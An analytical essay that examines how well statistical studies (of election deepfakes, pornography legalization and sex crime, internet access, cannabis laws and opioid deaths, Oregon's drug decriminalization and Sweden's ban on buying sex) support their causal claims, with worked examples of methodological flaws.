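A country holds a national election only every few years, and each gives one result. An effect on some voters is also diluted in the national total. If 5% of voters see a fabricated video and it turns one in ten of them against its target, the target loses 0.5 percentage points. That can decide a close race, but polls are rarely accurate enough to detect it. If a tenth of the electorate saw a video and a candidate blames it for a loss of 4 points, the claim implies that the video changed the votes of 40% of its viewers.

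Suppose final polls typically miss a candidate's share by 3 points, and that a fabricated video released after those polls costs its target 1 point. A researcher could compare the polls' errors in elections with and without such a video, but would need about 141 elections of each kind to detect the effect with 80% power. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, expected more than 100 national elections in 2025. At that rate, the comparison would take nearly three years of the world's national elections, and the technology would change a great deal in that time. If videos targeted several parties in the same election, their effects could partly cancel out.

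Researchers tally incidents. Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries* reports the main finding of a study for the Catalan government, which covers incidents from 2023 to 2026. In one incident, a fabricated video from Buenos Aires in 2025 appeared to show a candidate withdrawing and endorsing a rival. The study is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but not that it changed any election result. It counts a country with one obscure video as affected, just like a country with thousands.

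Tallies also depend on how many incidents get reported. The International Panel on the Information Environment built its database of incidents in the 2024 elections from media coverage (IPIE, 2025), so countries with more journalists checking videos will tend to appear to have more incidents. Monitoring platforms directly avoids some of this bias but takes much more work. Democracy Reporting International's monitoring covered six national elections in the EU between 2023 and 2025, as well as the 2024 European Parliament elections in 15 countries.

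### Flat lines and sudden jumps

A national figure that has barely moved, which defenders of generative AI sometimes cite, can rule out large effects. If the figure is uncertain by 10% in either direction, 20% of people use a tool, and non-users are unaffected, then the tool has not raised or lowered users' average risk by more than half. It could still have raised their risk by 30%, which would be alarming for a serious harm.

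Critics more often point to a jump, and jumps are common. Suppose 40 countries each publish eight statistics that might respond to AI, and each statistic typically moves by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to AI. In any year, about 15 of the 320 figures will move by more than 10%, and about seven of those will be rises. Someone who looks for a country where harm rose after a new model came out will nearly always find one. A jump is much stronger evidence if the critic named the country and the statistic in advance, because any one figure has only about a 2% chance of rising by more than 10% in a given year.

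## What did studies of pornography laws and sex crime establish?

People who fear that AI-made sexual images will increase abuse and people who hope they will reduce it can both cite legalization studies, which are much older than the technology. These studies examine how harms such as crime or deaths changed after a government lifted, loosened or imposed a ban. From the 1970s on, researchers compared police records from before and after countries legalized pornography. Some concluded that pornography takes the place of sexual offending, which is the substitution argument. Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss (2010), in *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic*, extended it to the abuse of children. They disapproved of material made with real children but suggested that "artificially produced materials might serve" instead. Image generators can now produce such material, so the evidence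 behind the suggestion matters more than it did in 2010.

### Four countries that stopped enforcing bans

The Danish criminologist Berl Kutchinsky began with Copenhagen, where the police recorded far fewer sex crimes in 1969 than in 1959. He thought people had come to take many of these offences less seriously and so reported them less. The data supported this explanation for every type of offence that had declined except peeping and physical offences against children.

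He then turned to rape and added three countries. Denmark legalized pornography in 1969, Sweden in 1970 and West Germany in 1973, while American prosecutors had largely stopped bringing cases by the mid-1970s. Kutchinsky (1992), in *The Politics of Pornography Research*, compared recorded rape with non-sexual violent crime:

| Country | Period | Recorded rape | Non-sexual violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
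| Denmark | 1964–1984 | up 50–60% | up 165% |
| Sweden | 1964–1984 | up 50–60% | up almost 200% |
| Sweden | 1964–1989 | up 115% | up 261% |
| West Germany | 1971–1982 | no increase | up 79% |

In the United States, recorded rape rose at the same pace as serious assault until 1980 and then levelled off, while other violence kept rising. Kutchinsky found no sign in these figures that pornography had substantially increased rape.

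Comparing rape with non-sexual violence is a form of difference-in-differences that uses another crime, rather than another country, as the control. If Danish rape would otherwise have grown as fast as other violence, it ended up about 40% lower than expected (1.55 / 2.65 = 0.58). But the two crimes might not otherwise have followed parallel trends. For instance, Danes may have started reporting fights they used to ignore, which would raise the benchmark without any change in rape.

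Kutchinsky's best evidence comes from differences between types of rape. In West Germany, rapes by strangers fell by 38% between 1971 and 1989, and group rapes fell by 57%. Victims report these crimes more often than other rapes, so a growing reluctance to go to the police is unlikely to explain the decline. In Sweden, the whole increase after 1975 was in completed rapes indoors, a category that includes rape by partners and dates. Kutchinsky attributed it to victims and police becoming more willing to treat such acts as rape.

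The legal scholar Steven Childress, whose review had called this research inconclusive, was not persuaded. Childress (1992), in *Pornography, "Serious Rape," and Statistics*, pointed out that pornography might most influence men who attack women they know. More rapes by acquaintances and more reporting of such rapes would look the same in police records. Childress also objected that Kutchinsky had chosen countries where pornography was plentiful, had measured its availability instead of its use, and had not separated its effect from that of the general loosening of attitudes in the 1960s. These objections are fair, and they apply as much to the claim that pornography causes rape as to the claim that it has no effect.

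Opponents of legalization used the same method with worse data. John Court argued that rape rises where pornography laws loosen, and reported that Copenhagen's rape rate had gone from 8.88 per 100,000 people in 1964 to 16.32 in 1974. According to Kutchinsky, the police figure for 1974 was 8.51, so the rate had not risen. Kutchinsky published the correction in 1985, yet a leading textbook reprinted Court's table in 1987. Court had also cited Singapore as a country with strict laws and a smaller increase, but its rate rose 69%, far more than Denmark's actual increase of about 4% over the same decade.

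### Japan's falling crime rates

Milton Diamond of the University of Hawaii and Ayako Uchiyama applied the approach to Japan, where courts and police gradually stopped treating most sexual images as obscene, with the largest shift around 1990 and 1991. *Real-life World Effects of Pornography* sets out their police figures for 1972 to 1995:

| Crime | Cases in 1972 | Cases in 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
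| Rape | 4,677 | 1,500 | −68% |
| Sexual assault | 3,139 | 3,644 | +16% |
| Murder | | | about −40% |
| Non-sexual assault | | | about −60% |

Most of the large fall in rape was matched by a fall in non-sexual assault. Relative to non-sexual assault, rape fell by only 20% (0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80), while sexual assault nearly tripled (1.16 / 0.40 = 2.9). A researcher could therefore use the same table to support either side of the argument, depending on which sex crime they picked.

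The timing does not favour substitution either. Diamond describes a steady decline in rape, but pornography spread slowly at first and then quickly. Sexual assaults stayed below 3,000 a year from 1975 to 1990 and had passed 3,600 by 1995, after the largest shift in policy. Adjusted for population growth, the 1995 rate was the same as in 1972, but the rise after 1990 remains.

Kutchinsky's check on reporting, which reassured him about West Germany, also gives a different result for Japan. The share of Japanese rapes committed by strangers rose from 61.6% in 1979 to 79.5% in 1995, so rapes by people the victim knew, which are the least likely to be reported, fell the most, as they would if reporting had dropped. Diamond argues that reporting probably improved, because the police set up specialist rape units in 1983 and crisis centres opened in the 1990s. He may be right, but Kutchinsky's check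 doesn't support him.

Popular articles tend to leave out this caution. JURIST's *Rape, Porn and Criminality* (2006) credits pornography with an 85% fall in American rape, from 2.7 victims per 1,000 people in 1980 to 0.4 in 2004, because the two trends match so well. Anything else that spread during those 24 years would also match, and the murder rate fell by almost half in the same period. Diamond's essay *Porn*, in the magazine *The Scientist*, likewise presents it as a scientific finding that sex crimes fall as pornography use rises.

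### The Czech Republic before and after 1989

The Czech study matters most for arguments about synthetic material because it includes a claim about children. Communist Czechoslovakia banned all pornography, even magazines such as Playboy. After the revolution of November 1989, the authorities interpreted the law far more loosely, and possessing child sexual abuse material was not a crime until October 2007. Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss used the Interior Ministry's yearly counts of reported crimes from the 1970s to 2007 to compare the averages before and after the change.

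Diamond and colleagues found that reports of child sexual abuse fell significantly after 1989, and that reports of peeping and indecent exposure also fell. Reported rapes rose briefly, then returned to their earlier range of about 500 to 750 a year. Robbery, assault and non-sexual murder rose sharply, but sexually motivated murder did not. They concluded that pornography had not increased sex crime and had probably given potential offenders another outlet.

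Diamond and colleagues used a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. A result of 2 or more usually counts as significant, and theirs for child sexual abuse was 6.7. But the test doesn't account for the order of the years, so it can't distinguish a change in 1989 from a decline that was already under way. Diamond and colleagues note that reported abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, for unknown reasons.

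A steady decline can produce a t value as large as the published one even if nothing changed in 1989. Suppose that reports fell by exactly 30 a year from 1974 to 2007. Comparing the 16 years up to 1989 with the 18 years after it gives a t of 9.7. Adding random yearly variation with a standard deviation of about 160 lowers t to roughly 6.7, the published value. A fairer test would extend the trend from before 1989 and check whether later counts fell below it, although a trend that lasts for 15 years may still end for unrelated reasons.

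The article also reports the same test result (t = 6.7, with the same degrees of freedom) for the fall in child abuse and for the finding that rape did not increase. At least one is presumably an error, since a t that large would mean the rape figures had changed significantly. The journal published a one-page erratum on 29 October 2011, which is worth checking before reusing the statistics. Correcting a t-value would not solve the problem of the earlier trend.

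The study has no control country to show what would have happened without legalization, and the same months brought the end of a police state, free elections, open borders and a market economy. In January 1990 President Václav Havel also freed more than 20,000 prisoners in an amnesty. Poland or Hungary would make poor controls because they were going through similar upheavals. The non-sexual crimes in the study can't replace a control country either. Robbery could rise because there was more to steal and the police had lost authority, but those changes reveal little about how often adults abuse children, most of whom they already know.

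The figures after 1989 don't closely follow the supply of pornography. Diamond and colleagues estimated supply from one publisher's magazine sales, which exceeded 4 million copies in 1995, and from household internet access, which rose from 5.8% in 2001 to 29.9% in 2007. Reported child abuse fell immediately after the revolution, when the market was just starting, and then climbed to peaks in 1995 and 1998. Diamond and colleagues attribute the later rise to a crackdown on child prostitution and to false accusations in custody and property disputes. That is plausible, but they don't question the decreases in the same way. A distracted police force could similarly have recorded fewer cases in 1990.

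Changes in the law also affect the rape figures. Until 2000, Czech police counted only forced heterosexual intercourse as rape, and a broader definition then added other forced acts. The broader definition should have raised the count but didn't, which supports the claim that legalization did not increase rape. However, the figures before and after 2000 measure different things. Annual counts also varied between 500 and 750, so an increase of 10%, or about 60 rapes a year, could go unnoticed.

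The claim about children has a more basic weakness. Neither magazine sales nor internet access measures how much child sexual abuse material circulated. Producing and distributing such material remained punishable after 1989, and the authorities gave it particular attention. The study therefore shows that reports of abuse fell while a country had no law against possession, but not that more of this material circulated or that the people who saw it committed fewer offences.

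### Several countries, one method

Diamond and colleagues' strongest argument is that similar results appeared in many places. They cite Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, Japan, Hong Kong, Shanghai, Croatia and Finland, which differ widely in religion, wealth and politics. A coincidental event in one country, such as the Czech amnesty, can't explain all of these results. In several places non-sexual crime rose over the same period, so a general fall in crime or in police recording doesn't explain the results there.

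Similar findings across several countries do count against the view that legal pornography quickly produces a wave of rape. They are weaker support for the view that pornography substitutes for sex crime, because the results differ more between countries than the summaries suggest. Recorded rape rose by half in Denmark and Sweden, stayed level in the Czech Republic and fell by two thirds in Japan, while other violence rose in Europe but fell in Japan. The only common result is that rape did not rise faster than other violence. Many of these societies were also becoming more open about sex, for reasons that affected pornography, the reporting of sex crimes and perhaps behaviour, and studying more such societies does not remove that confounder.

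Kingston and Malamuth (2011), in *Problems with aggregate data and the importance of individual differences*, criticised the Czech study for relying on national totals. Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss (2011) replied in *Rejoinder to Kingston and Malamuth (2011)*, which cites Robinson's work on literacy in the 1930 census. Using national totals to study a country's crime rate does not commit the ecological fallacy (inferring individual behaviour from group data), but the totals cannot confirm that potential offenders use pornography instead of offending, because that is a claim about individuals.

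In *Does exposure to non-consenting adult or to child pornography increase risk*, Malamuth reviews research on individuals and concludes that pornography may add to the risk of sexual aggression only among men already predisposed to it by other causes. National totals could easily fail to show such an effect if these men are few or if pornography lowers the risk for others.

### Three studies of internet access

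Later researchers used a better design. They reasoned that internet access made pornography cheap and private, so they compared places within a country where access spread at different rates, rather than comparing a country with its own past.

Kendall (2007), in *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet*, used data on American states from 1998 to 2003. Between 1995 and 2003, reported rape fell by 4.7 per 100,000 people in the 26 jurisdictions where home internet access grew fastest and by 2.5 in the other 25, a difference-in-differences of −2.2. From 1990 to 1995, before most homes were online, the change was practically the same in both groups. In a regression with many controls, each additional 10 percentage points of internet access was associated with 7.3% fewer reported rapes.

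Kendall then tested whether internet access was also associated with declines in 25 other crimes, where he expected no effect. Only prostitution declined significantly, and murder did not. The decline in rape arrests was concentrated among males aged 15 to 19, who mostly lived with their parents and so gained the most privacy from internet access. These patterns are much more convincing than a national trend, because a confounder would have to affect rape but few other crimes, and teenagers more than adults.

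The size of the effect is less certain. Kendall reran the regression with all 8,192 combinations of 13 control variables. The estimate was negative each time, but the average was less than half the headline figure and only 31% of the versions were significant at the 5% level. Home internet access rose by 31 percentage points between 1998 and 2003, so the headline estimate implies that rape fell by about 20% nationally. The FBI's rate fell by about 6%. The two numbers can differ because of the missing intercept, but for both to be right, something else would have had to push rape up by about 17% in five years.

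Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2012) came to the opposite conclusion in *Broadband Internet*, a Norwegian study. As an instrument for internet use, they used a public programme that installed broadband access points between 2000 and 2008. The programme's budget was limited, so some places had to wait, for reasons that presumably had little to do with crime. They found that more internet use led to substantially more reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes.

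Bhuller and colleagues distinguish three ways this could happen. The internet could make victims more likely to report a crime, help offenders and victims meet, or make people more likely to offend. They examined reporting behaviour and police investigations and found no sign that reporting explained the increase. They infer that the internet made some people more likely to offend, possibly because they watched more pornography. The pornography explanation is uncertain because the data record internet use, not what people did online.

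A German study reached a third result. Homes more than 4,200 metres from a telephone distribution point couldn't get broadband without costly new infrastructure. Engineers had laid out the telephone network in the 1960s, so they hadn't planned it around internet use. Nolte (2017), in *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder*, used this distance to compare municipalities and found fewer recorded cases of child sexual abuse where broadband was available, but no effect on rape.

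| Study | Measure of internet access | Rape | Child sexual abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall, United States | Homes online | Fell | No separate estimate |
| Bhuller and colleagues, Norway | Broadband, through a public programme | Rose | No effect, according to Nolte |
| Nolte, Germany | Broadband, through distance | No effect | Fell |

The German result fits the substitution argument best. Its published version, *The internet effects on sex crime offenses* (Diegmann, 2019), by the same researcher under a new surname, reaches the same conclusion. But the estimate is too large to take literally. Each extra percentage point of broadband availability goes with 0.059 fewer cases per 10,000 people. Availability rose from zero to 84%, which implies about 5 fewer cases per 10,000, but the recorded rate before broadband was only about 1. Even Nolte's smallest estimate, 0.023, implies that abuse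 would have roughly tripled without broadband. The instrument gives the effect for places near the distance limit, which may not apply elsewhere, but the size of these estimates is still a reason for caution.

Nolte also found that illegal pornography cases increased with internet access, and took this as a sign that offenders were consuming material instead of abusing children. But these cases are also crimes, and many involve images of real children.

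All three studies might be right about their own country. More internet access meant slow home connections in the United States and fast ones in Norway and Germany, and in all three countries it brought chat rooms and dating sites as well as pornography. Because the studies disagree, none of them can give a general rate at which pornography prevents or causes rape.

### What this implies for synthetic material

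The legalization studies give little support to critics' prediction that AI-made sexual images will quickly cause a large rise in recorded rape or child abuse. Pornography went from scarce to abundant in Denmark and the Czech Republic without a large rise that could clearly be attributed to it. A large increase in these crimes could have stayed hidden only if the reporting rate had fallen steeply, and that rate probably rose in most of the countries studied. The Norwegian study is the main reason not to dismiss the critics altogether. Slow effects also remain possible, because Kendall's design detects only changes within the same year.

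Defenders of synthetic material need much stronger evidence, because they claim that it prevents abuse. The Czech comparison can't separate the effect of legalization from the effects of the revolution, and studies of internet access disagree about whether it increases or reduces sex crime. The starting point is also different today, because almost anyone online can find more pornography than they could ever watch, whereas many Czechs first gained access to it in 1989. If pornography does replace some offences, most of that reduction may have already happened, and an AI tool would add little to it.

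Even a valid estimate of the effect on police-recorded rape or child abuse would leave out many of the harms people attribute to these tools. Suppose a country records 800 cases of physical child abuse in the year before an image generator appears and 800 in the year after. In the second year, 3,000 pupils also discover that someone has used the generator to make sexual images of them. A before-and-after study like the Czech one would show no change, because nobody touched these children and the police may record their cases under another offence or not at all.

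Victims of earlier abuse are missing from such counts as well. As the CyberTipline reports showed, abuse material has turned up in AI companies' training data. Training a model on genuine abuse images, or altering an existing image of a victim, makes new use of a real child's abuse without adding a case to the year's crime figures. Offenders can also use fabricated images to blackmail a child, and investigators can lose time trying to identify children who don't exist, which can delay help for real ones.

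## Why did later studies of drug and prostitution laws disagree?

Researchers who studied pornography laws depended on police records, which change when victims become more or less willing to report a crime. Studies of drug laws can use a better measure, overdose deaths, because nearly all of them are recorded on death certificates. Many also compare dozens of American states instead of a few countries. The studies still disagree, sometimes about whether a law reduced or increased deaths.

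### Medical cannabis and opioid deaths

Some people with chronic pain might take cannabis instead of opioid painkillers, which are far more likely to kill them. *Medical cannabis laws and opioid analgesic overdose mortality in the United States* (Bachhuber et al., 2014) therefore compared opioid deaths in states with and without medical cannabis laws. Three states had such laws before 1999, and ten more passed them by 2010. In a two-way fixed effects regression on data from 1999 to 2010, states with a law had 24.8% fewer deaths from opioid painkillers (95% interval 9.5% to 37.5%).

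The gap grew from 19.9% in a law's first year to 33.3% in its sixth. The first-year fall is suspiciously large, because few patients could have signed up by then. The later growth can look like a sign of cause and effect, since more patients sign up each year.

Chelsea Shover of Stanford University and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2019. They got similar results for the original years, so differences in method could not explain why the result changed when they extended the data to 2017. The same regression then showed 22.7% more deaths in states with a law, according to the Recovery Research Institute. Shover told Route Fifty (2019) that anyone who believed the first result would find it hard to reject the second.

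Chihuri and Li (2019), in *State marijuana laws and opioid overdose mortality*, reviewed the original study and three others. Together with Shover's result, the estimates climb with the last year of data:

| Years of data | Opioid deaths associated with a medical cannabis law |
|---|---|
| 1999–2010 | −24.8% |
| 1999–2013 | −7.2% |
| 1992–2013 | −4.8% |
| 2011–2014 | +1.7% |
| 1999–2017 | +22.7% |

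Chihuri and Li pooled the first four and found an 8% reduction that was not statistically significant. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it can't remove a bias that depends on the period.

The likeliest source of that bias is the opioid epidemic itself, which reached different states at different times. Shover pointed out that the states with early cannabis laws were mostly in the West, where the epidemic was slow to arrive. Suppose that cannabis laws have no effect at all, and that opioid deaths per 100,000 people develop like this:

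| | 2000 | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West (law in 2005) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| East (law in 2012) | 6 | 12 | 30 |

Between 2000 and 2010, deaths per 100,000 rise by 2 in the West and by 6 in the East, so the western law seems to have prevented 4. Between 2010 and 2017, they rise by 18 in the East and by 6 in the West, so the eastern law seems to have added 12. A regression on all three years averages the two comparisons and gives +4. Adding the 2017 data therefore changes the estimate from −4 to +4, although the laws had no effect. The apparent growth in the benefit in the original study could also have arisen because the death rate in the East rose further above that in the West.

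The dilution formula could have raised doubts about both results. If 2.5% of people use medical cannabis, roughly the American share at the time, a 22.7% rise in deaths requires their risk to be 1 + 0.227 / 0.025, or about ten times what it would otherwise have been. The 24.8% fall is even harder to explain. If patients would otherwise have had an average risk, cannabis could have prevented at most 2.5% of deaths. A 24.8% fall would require patients to have had about ten times the average risk and cannabis to have prevented all of their deaths.

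Neither calculation is conclusive, because pain patients have a higher risk than most people and a law may also change what non-patients use. A more believable effect would still be much smaller. If patients had five times the average risk and cannabis halved their risk, opioid deaths would fall by about 6%. In the simulations with invented opioid laws, the standard methods almost never detected an effect of that size.

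Nguyen, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *Recreational and Medical Cannabis Legalization and Opioid Prescriptions and Mortality*, used data from 2006 to 2020 and a newer form of difference-in-differences. They counted a state as treated once its cannabis shops had opened. They compared it only with states where shops had not yet opened but which already had the same other opioid laws, such as those easing access to the antidote naloxone. They found no discernible association between either recreational or medical cannabis laws and opioid deaths overall.

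Their estimate for medical cannabis laws is still 3.09 extra deaths per 100,000 people, against an average of 10.5. That is a 29% rise, which is larger than Shover's, and the 95% interval runs from a 2% fall to a 61% rise. Recreational laws were associated with 3.05 fewer deaths per 100,000, with an interval from a 78% fall to a 20% rise. These intervals are so wide that we can learn little from state death rates about the effect of cannabis laws, and the newer method has not shown that the laws make no difference.

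Nguyen and colleagues did find a significant fall in deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, after recreational cannabis laws. This was one of six results by type of drug, and six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. Fentanyl also arrived late in western states such as Colorado and Washington, where the first recreational shops opened, so the problem that misled the early studies may affect this result too, though with a different drug.

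### Oregon decriminalizes drugs

The dispute about Oregon also centres on fentanyl. In November 2020 the state's voters passed Measure 110, which from 1 February 2021 replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug with a $100 fine. People could avoid the fine by completing a health assessment. Selling drugs remained a crime. Later that February, Washington's supreme court struck down that state's possession law, but in July legislators made possession a crime again, though a less serious one. Oregon restored criminal penalties in September 2024.

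Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, built a synthetic control for Oregon from other states' monthly death rates since 2018. From February to December 2021, 977 people in Oregon died of unintentional overdoses, compared with 796 in the synthetic control, a difference of 181 deaths, or 23%. When Spencer repeated the analysis for each of the other states, Oregon ranked first of 50, which gives a p-value of 0.02.

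Spruha Joshi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *One-year association of drug possession law change with fatal drug overdose* (2023). They counted both intentional and unintentional fatal overdoses up to March 2022 and, according to NYU Langone, compared Oregon with a blend of 13 states. The difference in fatal overdoses was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

The two studies' estimates are fairly close. Joshi and colleagues found an average of 0.27 extra deaths per 100,000 people a month, or about 11 deaths, while Spencer found about 16. Both studies suggest that deaths rose more in Oregon than in its synthetic control, and they disagree mainly about whether chance could explain the difference.

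Neither study adjusted for the arrival of fentanyl in Oregon. Spencer assumed that Measure 110 was the only change in early 2021 that affected overdose deaths. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*. For each state, they found the half-year when fentanyl jumped as a share of the police-seized samples identified by forensic laboratories. The jump came in New England in late 2014 and then in states further and further west. Washington's jump came between July and December 2020, and Oregon's followed in the next half-year, just as Measure 110 took effect.

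Without adjusting for fentanyl, Zoorob and colleagues found 1.83 extra deaths per 100,000 people per half-year in Oregon, which was highly statistically significant. After the adjustment, the estimate was −0.51, with a 95% interval from −1.70 to 0.69. That interval corresponds to between 289 fewer and 117 more deaths over 2021 and 2022. When they also added fentanyl to a regression from Spencer's study, the estimate for Oregon fell from 0.25 extra deaths per 100,000 people per month to 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

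Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, extended the data to the end of 2023 and used synthetic controls to estimate 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington. The table converts all the Oregon estimates to the same unit.

| Study | Last month of data | Adjusts for fentanyl | Extra deaths per 100,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | December 2021 | No | +0.39 |
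| Joshi and colleagues | March 2022 | No | +0.27 |
| Zoorob and colleagues, unadjusted | December 2022 | No | +0.31 |
| Zoorob and colleagues, adjusted | December 2022 | Yes | −0.09 |
| Hall and colleagues, main estimate | December 2023 | No | +0.81 |

Every estimate without an adjustment for fentanyl is positive. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to make the adjustment, and how.

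### Adjusting for something the law may have changed

Adjusting for a confounder removes bias, but adjusting for a consequence of the law can remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. For example, if a study of a school chatbot ban adjusted for how many pupils use chatbots, it would compare schools with equal use and find little effect even if the ban had worked by reducing use.

If traffickers were going to bring fentanyl to Oregon in 2021 anyway, it is a confounder and researchers should adjust for it. If dealers sold more of it because their customers no longer feared arrest, its spread was one way the law caused deaths. Scientific American reported that Keith Humphreys, one of Shover's co-authors on the cannabis study, doubted that fentanyl's spread was unrelated to policy. Zoorob and colleagues acknowledge that the law may have contributed, but reply that fentanyl surged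 in the four states bordering Oregon in the same period, which suggests that it would have come regardless.

Hall and colleagues raise a different problem, which would remain even if the law didn't affect the drug supply. Police who stop arresting people for possession send fewer drugs to the laboratory. Suppose they submit 1,000 samples in the half-year before the law, of which 100 contain fentanyl. In the half-year after it, they again submit 100 samples containing fentanyl but only 400 others. Fentanyl's share rises from 10% to 20%, even though there is no more fentanyl on the streets.

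In Zoorob and colleagues' model, each additional percentage point of fentanyl is associated with 0.16 more deaths per 100,000 people per half-year. Adjusting for the false rise of 10 points would therefore remove 1.6 deaths, nearly all of the unadjusted estimate of 1.83. The example is hypothetical, but Spencer reports that drug possession arrests did fall by almost 60% in Oregon between 2020 and 2021, compared with about 30% nationally.

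The two estimates can still be useful together. Let U be the unadjusted estimate, A the adjusted one, and s the share of Oregon's unusual rise in measured fentanyl that the law caused, whether by changing the drug supply or by changing what police seized. The adjustment subtracts the whole of U − A, but the part that the law caused belongs in its effect. So, assuming that deaths rise in a straight line with the measure,

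effect of the law = A + s × (U − A).

With A = −0.51 and U = 1.83, the results for Oregon are:

| Share of the fentanyl rise due to the law | Effect per 100,000 per half-year | Deaths, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.51 | −87 |
| 22% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.66 | +112 |
| 100% | +1.83 | +310 |

The conclusion reverses if the law accounts for more than about a fifth of the rise, even before considering the wide margins of error. Evidence from neighbouring states suggests that the drug itself accounts for a small share of the rise, while the fall in arrests suggests that the measure accounts for a larger one.

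Other measures of fentanyl have problems too. City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, an opinion piece by Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, reports that Hall and colleagues still find extra deaths when they adjust for fentanyl samples per person, or for fentanyl's share of opioid samples. But if the supply of fentanyl doubles while police seize half as large a share of it, the number of samples per person stays the same. Adjusting for that number would then remove none of the effect of the added fentanyl, and the deaths it caused would be attributed to the law. A measure that doesn't depend on the police, such as traces of fentanyl in wastewater, would be better than either.

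### Neighbours and an additional year of data

The strongest evidence against decriminalization comes from three states that border Oregon. According to City Journal, Hall and colleagues applied the same methods to California, Nevada and Idaho and found no comparable rise in overdose deaths, even though fentanyl surged there at about the same time in Zoorob and colleagues' data. If fentanyl's late arrival in the West explained all of Oregon's rise, synthetic controls should have underpredicted deaths in those states too.

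Aaron Brown noted in Reason's *No, a new study does not 'lay to rest' the debate* (2026) that overdose deaths per head rose at least as much in Alaska and West Virginia as in Oregon between 2019 and 2023, although neither state decriminalized drugs. This comparison works as a placebo test. It shows that large local increases happen without such a law, which weakens the case that Oregon's law caused the increase there. It doesn't prove that the law was harmless, since deaths can rise for more than one reason.

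Brown puts Oregon and Washington among the top 10% of states for increases during the period. If the two were independent, the chance of both being in that group would be below 1%. But they are neighbours, and fentanyl reached them within about half a year of each other, so they are closer to a single observation, which would have a 10% chance of being in that group.

Washington is also an awkward example of decriminalization because possession was legal there for only five months, while the estimate of 1,895 deaths covers nearly three years. Zoorob and colleagues found that deaths accelerated after possession became a crime again. The new penalties were much lighter than the old ones and arrests stayed low, which could justify including the later period, but the study would then measure weaker enforcement more than a change in the law.

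Additional years of data help less in deciding which Oregon study to trust than they seem to with the cannabis studies. City Journal reports that even Zoorob and colleagues' preferred method gives a significant rise in deaths once the data include 2023, and that the estimated effects grow over time. Decriminalization could have done more damage the longer it lasted. Alternatively, fentanyl could still have been spreading in Oregon when deaths had levelled off in states it had reached years earlier. In that case, deaths in a synthetic control built mostly from those states would fall further below Oregon's every month, even without Measure 110.

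People on both sides have treated a single study as conclusive. In 2024 Todd Korthuis, an addiction specialist in Oregon, said fentanyl was "the whole story". Lehman wrote in 2026 that the new estimates should end the debate. Hansen disagreed, telling Reason in *Did decriminalizing drugs lead to more deaths in Washington and Oregon?* (2026) that the paper "restarts the debate" and that fentanyl caused most of the rise in both states.

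Hansen's remark narrows the disagreement. OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that a three-year project at Portland State University concluded that the pandemic and fentanyl were the main drivers of drug deaths. ACSH's *On Oregon's "Failed Experiment"* describes a 2026 comparison with neighbouring states that also suggests decriminalization was not the dominant factor. Both findings could be right even if the law added several hundred deaths a year. So far, the evidence suggests the law more likely raised deaths than lowered them, but the size of the effect is very uncertain and could be zero.

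### Sweden's ban on buying sex

In January 1999 Sweden made it a crime to buy sex but not to sell it. In a March 2024 paper in the *Journal of Population Economics*, the economist Riccardo Ciacci claimed that the ban had increased rape by 44% to 62%. The idea resembles the substitution argument about pornography, with prostitution as the outlet that the law removed.

The ban took effect throughout Sweden on the same day, so no region without it was available for comparison. Ciacci used monthly figures for Swedish regions and looked for a jump in reported rapes at the start of 1999, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The model also included a separate effect for each year and each month of the year to account for general changes and seasonal patterns.

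Those additions made the effect of the ban impossible to estimate. In simplified form, the model is

reported rapes = a + b × ban + c × t + year effect + month effect,

where t counts months and b is the effect of the ban. Because the ban began on 1 January, every year lies entirely before or entirely after it. The year effects can already reproduce any jump between 1998 and 1999, so nothing in the data can separate them from b. The time trend has the same problem, because the year and the month together determine t.

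Statistical software deals with such redundancy by deleting terms until the equation has a single solution. Flores-Lagunes (2024), in *Report of the Ad-hoc Scientific Committee on Ciacci (2024)*, lists the terms that disappeared: the effects for January and December, and those for 1997 and 2001. Removing both months forces the model to treat any difference between January and December as part of the time trend. Removing both years forces it to explain any difference between 1997 and 2001 by the trend and the ban. The simplified model then has the solution

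b = (2001 average − 1997 average) − (48 / 11) × (December − January),

where 48 is the number of months from 1997 to 2001 and 11 the number from January to December.

Suppose that a region averages 100 rapes a month in every year, and that December always has 4 fewer than January. The model's trend becomes −4/11 a month, which would lower the figure by 17.5 over 48 months. Since the 2001 average equals the 1997 average, the model must include a jump of +17.5 to cancel the trend, and this jump appears as a 17.5% increase in rape caused by the ban. Ciacci's actual model was more elaborate, but his critics made the same objection, that it measured the difference between December and January.

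The critics, economists Joop Adema, Olle Folke and Johanna Rickne, note in *Re-Analysis of Ciacci, R. (2024)* (2025) that reported rapes in Sweden were flat around the time of the reform. If the reform had raised reported rapes by 44% to 62%, something else would have had to cut them by 31% to 38% at the same time to keep the total flat. An average that counts small and large regions equally can rise while the national total does not, because a few additional cases are a large percentage increase in a small region. But such an average would tell us little about Sweden as a whole. Comparing the estimate with a chart of the national figures would have raised the question before anyone examined the model.

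The journal's committee found no misconduct but called the problem a "fundamental error" and said the true estimate was probably smaller and less precise. It recommended replacing the year effects with a smooth trend around the start of the ban. It also proposed a placebo test, which would estimate the jump from 1997 to 1998, when no law changed, and subtract it from the jump a year later.

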